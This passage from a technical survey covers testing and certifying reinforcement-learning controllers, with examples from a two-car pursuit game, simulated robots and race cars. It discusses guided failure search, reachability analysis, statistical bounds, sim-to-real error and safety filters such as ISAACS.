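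The starts also have to be fresh. If a tester finds three failures, retrains the attacker on them and then gets a clean result from the same 500 starts, the formula doesn't apply, because the attacker's training now includes some of those starts.

### Searching for bad starts

Testing from random starts is a slow way to find rare failures. One of the agents Uesato and colleagues tested, which controls a simulated human body, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the agent's training, which took 300,000 episodes, would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

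Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent failed too seldom to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier stages of its training, when it failed more often. The search draws a batch of random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. They tried it on five agents in each of two tasks, and the table gives the results for the median agent:

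| | Simulated driving | Simulated human body |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes per failure found | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the human body. Including the time to train it, the predictor reduced the time taken by factors of 27 and 61.

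A search that goes looking for trouble can't report its raw failure rate as the agent's failure rate. But the tester can correct for the biased choice of starts by weighting each failure. If p(x) is the probability of start *x* in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the search, then

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Say 1% of starts are hard, the agent fails from a tenth of those, and it never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random tests would show one failure on average. If half of the 1,000 tests use hard starts, they show about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is again 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%.

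Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with this method, compared with 510,000 with random testing, to estimate the human-body agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. They also compared 50 saved versions of the agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. Using the guided estimates, they picked out a version more than three times as reliable.

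The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may assign a very low risk to the starts that expose it, and the search will rarely try them. The estimated failure rate is then usually too low. A much simpler search, which reran the starts that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, although that agent did sometimes fall.

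In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) look for dangerous situations without using the agent. Their program plays the video game Super Mario Bros. by depth-first search, backtracking whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. Along the successful route it marks the boundary states, where Mario can still survive but one wrong action leads to certain death. The tester then replays the route up to a boundary state and hands control to the agent for the next 40 steps.

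Tappler and colleagues report that the agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38% of these tests, while an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary states exposed more failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while the agents had trained for days on a cluster. The failure percentages measure how well the agents escape from danger. They aren't failure rates for ordinary play, because an agent may seldom get into those situations by itself.

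*A Search-Based Testing Approach* (2022) introduced STARLA, which searches for failing runs within a limited budget. The paper calls exhaustive testing of reinforcement-learning agents impossible, which is true for all possible runs but not for a restricted list of opponent sequences from one start. More recent tools include *Gimitest* and the 2026 falsification method by Elimelech and colleagues, which earlier sections described. Any of these tools could suggest starts for the two-car test, but they are hardly needed to find the attacker's failures there, since it lost to a listed sequence from a third of the sampled starts where it had won the rollout.

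### Enclosing every run from a region

Ruling out failures from every state in a region requires a proof that covers all those states at once. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) defines reachability analysis as computing the set of all states that a system can reach within a limited time. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the analysis computes a simpler shape that encloses it.

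For the two-car game, a reachability analysis could start with a small box of start states. It would find every action the attacker's network might output in that box, allow the defender every turn rate between −3 and 3, and compute a new box that contains every possible next state. It would repeat this for each later step. If the boxes never touch the failure states and the last one lies inside the target, the attacker wins from every start in the first box. The defender could change its turn rate at any step, so the result would not depend on the hold interval.

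If a box touches a failure state, the result is inconclusive, because the box also contains states that no real run can reach. These extra states build up over time, which mathematicians call the wrapping effect. Suppose a square turns by 45° at each step and the program encloses it in an upright box. The first box is √2 times as wide as the square. The program then has to enclose the whole turned box, so the width grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but its box is 16 times as wide as the square.

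A second cause is discarding the information about which action goes with which state. For example, suppose a controller observes a position *x* between −1 and 1 and moves by −0.5*x*. The next position is 0.5*x*, so the true range halves at every step. If the program bounds the position and the movement separately, it adds a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

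Better tools use more flexible shapes and keep track of how actions depend on states. They can also split the first box, but halving it in all six dimensions makes 64 smaller boxes. Splitting may not help at a state where the attacker is about to choose between passing the defender on the left or the right, because the tool has to follow both choices even from a tiny box.

The limit of these tools depends on the number of state dimensions, the size of the starting region and the length of the run, as well as the size of the network. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a standard benchmark for verification, have 300 hidden neurons each. The two-car network has 1,536, and a proof would have to cover its reactions for up to 100 steps. Tappler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that verification couldn't yet handle deep networks of industrial size, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*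 (2026) still lists scalability among the current challenges. A yearly competition compares tools on neural-network controllers coupled to physical models, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round.

Larsen and co-authors studied decision-tree controllers, which are simpler to analyse than neural networks. They proved that no program can decide in every case whether such a controller is safe over unlimited time, even for very simple dynamics. A program can decide whether the controller is safe over a limited time, but this can take an impractical amount of computation.

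*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) compares the coverage of formal methods and sampling. Formal methods can cover a large volume of scenarios at once, but they may take tedious work that depends on the controller's mathematics. Sampling covers scattered scenarios but works with any simulator. Sampling is more realistic for a network as large as the two-car attacker's.

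### Certifying a learned safe set by sampling

A tester can also use sampling to correct the network's predictions. For each of 500 random starts, the tester subtracts the predicted value from the exhaustive value to get the error, which is positive when the network was too optimistic. If δ is the largest of the 500 errors, the same formula as before gives 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of all starts have an error above δ.

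Now trust a prediction of success only when the predicted value is below −δ. The attacker can fail from such a start only if the error there is more than δ, because

$$V(s) < -\delta \ \text{ and } \ J(s) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(s) - V(s) > \delta$$

where V is the predicted value and J is the exhaustive value. If δ is 0.12, the tester trusts a prediction of −0.15 but not one of −0.10. Researchers have certified safe sets learned by DeepReach with statistical bounds of a similar kind.

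The 0.6% is a share of all starts, so if only a quarter of them pass the cut-off, up to 2.4% of the trusted starts could still be false successes. Testing 500 new starts drawn from the trusted set would bound that set's failure rate at 0.6% if none of them failed.

One very wrong prediction can make δ so large that hardly any start passes. The tester can instead set δ to the sixth-largest error, which raises the 0.6% to about 2.1%. The certificate also covers only the opponent that produced the errors. If the tester used rollouts instead of the full list, the certificate would cover the attacker only against the learned defender.

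### Proving that a bad run never ends

Rigorous computation can also confirm a failure. If a simulation stops after 100 steps with the attacker still circling, it can't show whether the attacker would ever have reached the target. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studies controllers for two tasks, holding a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a cart. Controllers with high average scores still had runs that scored very badly for a long time, and the paper proves that a few of these runs repeat forever.

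The proof starts from a repeating run found by ordinary simulation. That run is only approximate, because a computer rounds every number. The program therefore writes the repeating run as a set of equations in which each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. It then applies a correction step similar to Newton's method. Let Y be an upper limit on how far one correction moves the approximate run, and let Z be the most by which the correction can multiply the distance between two nearby candidates. If Z is below 1, an exact repeating run exists within a distance of

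$$\frac{Y}{1 - Z}$$

of the approximate one, as long as the limit on Z holds over that whole distance. With Y = 0.000001 and Z = 0.5, the exact run is at most 0.000002 away. The program does all this in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range that must contain the true value, so rounding can't spoil the proof.

The wrapping effect makes long runs difficult even here. For one bad run of 1,000 steps, Cyranka and colleagues needed numbers with 163 binary digits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. They proved that one deep neural network has a bad run that never ends, and found many more bad runs in controllers made of short formulas, which engineers often prefer because they are easier to understand. In the two-car game, if the defender's actions repeat in a cycle, the same kind of proof could show that the attacker in an unfinished run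 never arrives, which extending the horizon cannot show.

### From the simulator to real cars

Every result so far concerns the simulator, which is an approximation. It advances the cars in small time steps using a numerical rule. Cyranka and colleagues separately test the effect of changing the rule or step size. They freeze a controller trained with one rule and run it with another. If it scores well only with its original rule, it has learned something about the simulator that may not be true of the machine.

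Small errors can accumulate. Suppose each simulated step is wrong by at most *e*, and a gap between the real and simulated states grows by at most a factor *c* per step. After *T* steps the gap is at most

$$e \, \frac{c^T - 1}{c - 1}$$

With *e* = 0.001, *c* = 1.05 and *T* = 50, this comes to 0.21, almost as large as the capture range of 0.25. A clean result with a wide margin would still hold despite a small gap, but one with a margin of 0.02 might not. If the real defender were 2% faster than the simulated one, it would travel 0.03 further in two units of time. The formula also fails where the attacker switches between two actions, because a tiny gap can then become a large one in a few steps. Repeating the whole test with slightly different speeds, turn rates and capture ranges is safer.

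Failures can also occur between time steps. Two cars driving straight at each other approach at 1.5 distance units per unit of time. With a time step of 0.05, the distance changes by 0.075 between checks, so a car could briefly come within capture range without the simulator recording a capture.

A real controller also takes time to sense, compute and steer. With a delay of 0.1 units of time, the attacker travels 0.075 and can turn by 17° before a new command takes effect. The tester can model this delay by making the simulator apply commands late. Each saved state in the tree must then include the commands not yet applied.

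The hardest errors to account for are actions that nobody listed. A real defender might brake, reverse or call in a second car, and no number of clean runs against left, straight and right tests the policy against those actions. A system can estimate the limits of disturbances such as wind or slippery ground while it operates. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that updates its assumed disturbance limit from its recent states and actions. This helps when conditions change slowly, but a sudden shove could exceed the estimate before the robot has any data on it.

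### Simulating the fallback before every action

A tester can't cover every state in advance, but a robot in operation only needs a result for its current state. The shield that Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2021 checks each action from that state and approves it only if a simulation shows that the learned policy, here called the fallback, could still succeed afterwards.

The scheme works for a lone car because it approves an action only if the fallback succeeds from the next state. The car will then have a working fallback when it reaches that state, even if the scheme approves no further action, provided it started in a state where the fallback succeeds. As an earlier section explained, the rollout forecast gave no false successes in the one-car task, which had no opponent. Hsu and colleagues add the condition that an accurate simulator is available at run time.

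With an opponent, one could try running the sequence list before every action. The two-car list takes 442,860 steps, or nearly half a second at a million steps per second, which is too slow for a moving car. A hold interval of ten reduces this to 3,630 steps, or about 4 milliseconds, but it assumes that the defender changes action only at set times. After one step, a real defender may begin a new turn that the previous check didn't simulate. Approval therefore no longer guarantees that the fallback will pass the next check, and there may be no approved alternative.

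ISAACS avoids this by enclosing every disturbance within a fixed limit. Before each action, the filter simulates the action and then the fallback with no disturbance. It calculates steering and speed corrections that would pull the car back towards this planned path, and then encloses all the deviations that disturbances could cause despite the corrections. In simplified form,

$$R_{t+1} = A R_t \oplus B D \oplus E$$

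R is the set of possible deviations, and A describes how a deviation carries over to the next step after correction. BD is the effect of one step's disturbance, and E allows for the error from treating the car's motion as linear. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.

In one dimension, let a disturbance push the car by up to 0.10 per step and let E be ±0.01. Without corrections, A is 1 and the deviation could reach 5.49 after 50 steps. If the corrections remove a fifth of any deviation at each step, A is 0.8 and the deviation never exceeds 0.55. The filter approves the action if the car can't hit anything from any position in these sets and the corrections stay within what the car can do.

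In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues prove that the car then stays safe for the whole planning period plus one step, whatever the disturbance does within its limit. If every possible path also ends in a region where the car can stay safe indefinitely, the guarantee has no time limit. They tested the filter on a simulated race car against the worst disturbance found by dynamic programming, from 395 starts where the fallback could cope but the car's ordinary controller would have crashed or broken another limit:

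| Check before each action | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Sign of the network's predicted value | 94% |
| One simulation against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Enclosure of all permitted disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

A clean result from 395 starts would by itself only bound the failure rate at about 0.8%, so the proof matters more than the count. The proof holds only if E contains the true linearisation error. The researchers allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5%, which is plausible but may not be enough in every state.

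The single simulation did well in these runs, but it isn't a reliable forecast everywhere. Of the states from which the fallback fails in the true worst case, 12% looked safe when the learned disturbance acted as the opponent. As in the two-car game, the learned opponent missed some winning moves.

The network's predicted value also achieved 100% when the filter stepped in slightly early, at a value of 0.05 instead of zero. That threshold came from trial and error and has no guarantee. Physical robots need similar margins even when the values come from a numerical solution. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) used one on a small wheeled robot because the grid was coarse and the robot acted only at fixed time steps.

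*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the guarantee of any such filter holds only within the limits of its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set. Assuming larger disturbances is safer, but it makes the filter interrupt the robot more often. Zhang and colleagues object to worst-case assumptions for the same reason, since other road users aren't usually trying to cause a crash.

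*TreeReach*, from SafeRoboticsLab, the laboratory behind ISAACS, is meant to reduce these interruptions. Its published code extends the ISAACS race-car experiment with a tree-based version of the enclosure. In the README's examples, the new filter has an intervention rate of 0.18, compared with 0.48 for the ISAACS filter. No paper on TreeReach appears to be public, and the README lists ISAACS and a 2024 paper on filters that simulate a game against a learned opponent as the works to cite. The README gives neither a proof nor a failure rate, so it is not yet clear whether the new filter keeps the full guarantee.

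A filter can also fail because its payoff ignores what happens later. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three learned filters in 1,000 simulated races each. The plain reach-avoid filter, which ignores what happens after the car gets ahead, kept the car safe in 56.8% of races. A filter trained only to avoid collisions kept it safe in 98.2%, but the car tended to get stuck behind a slower opponent and overtook once per race on average. The third filter also required the car to stay safe and keep its lead after getting ahead. With this filter, the car was safe in 98.0% of races (95% interval 96.9% to 98.7%) and overtook 9.6 times per race.
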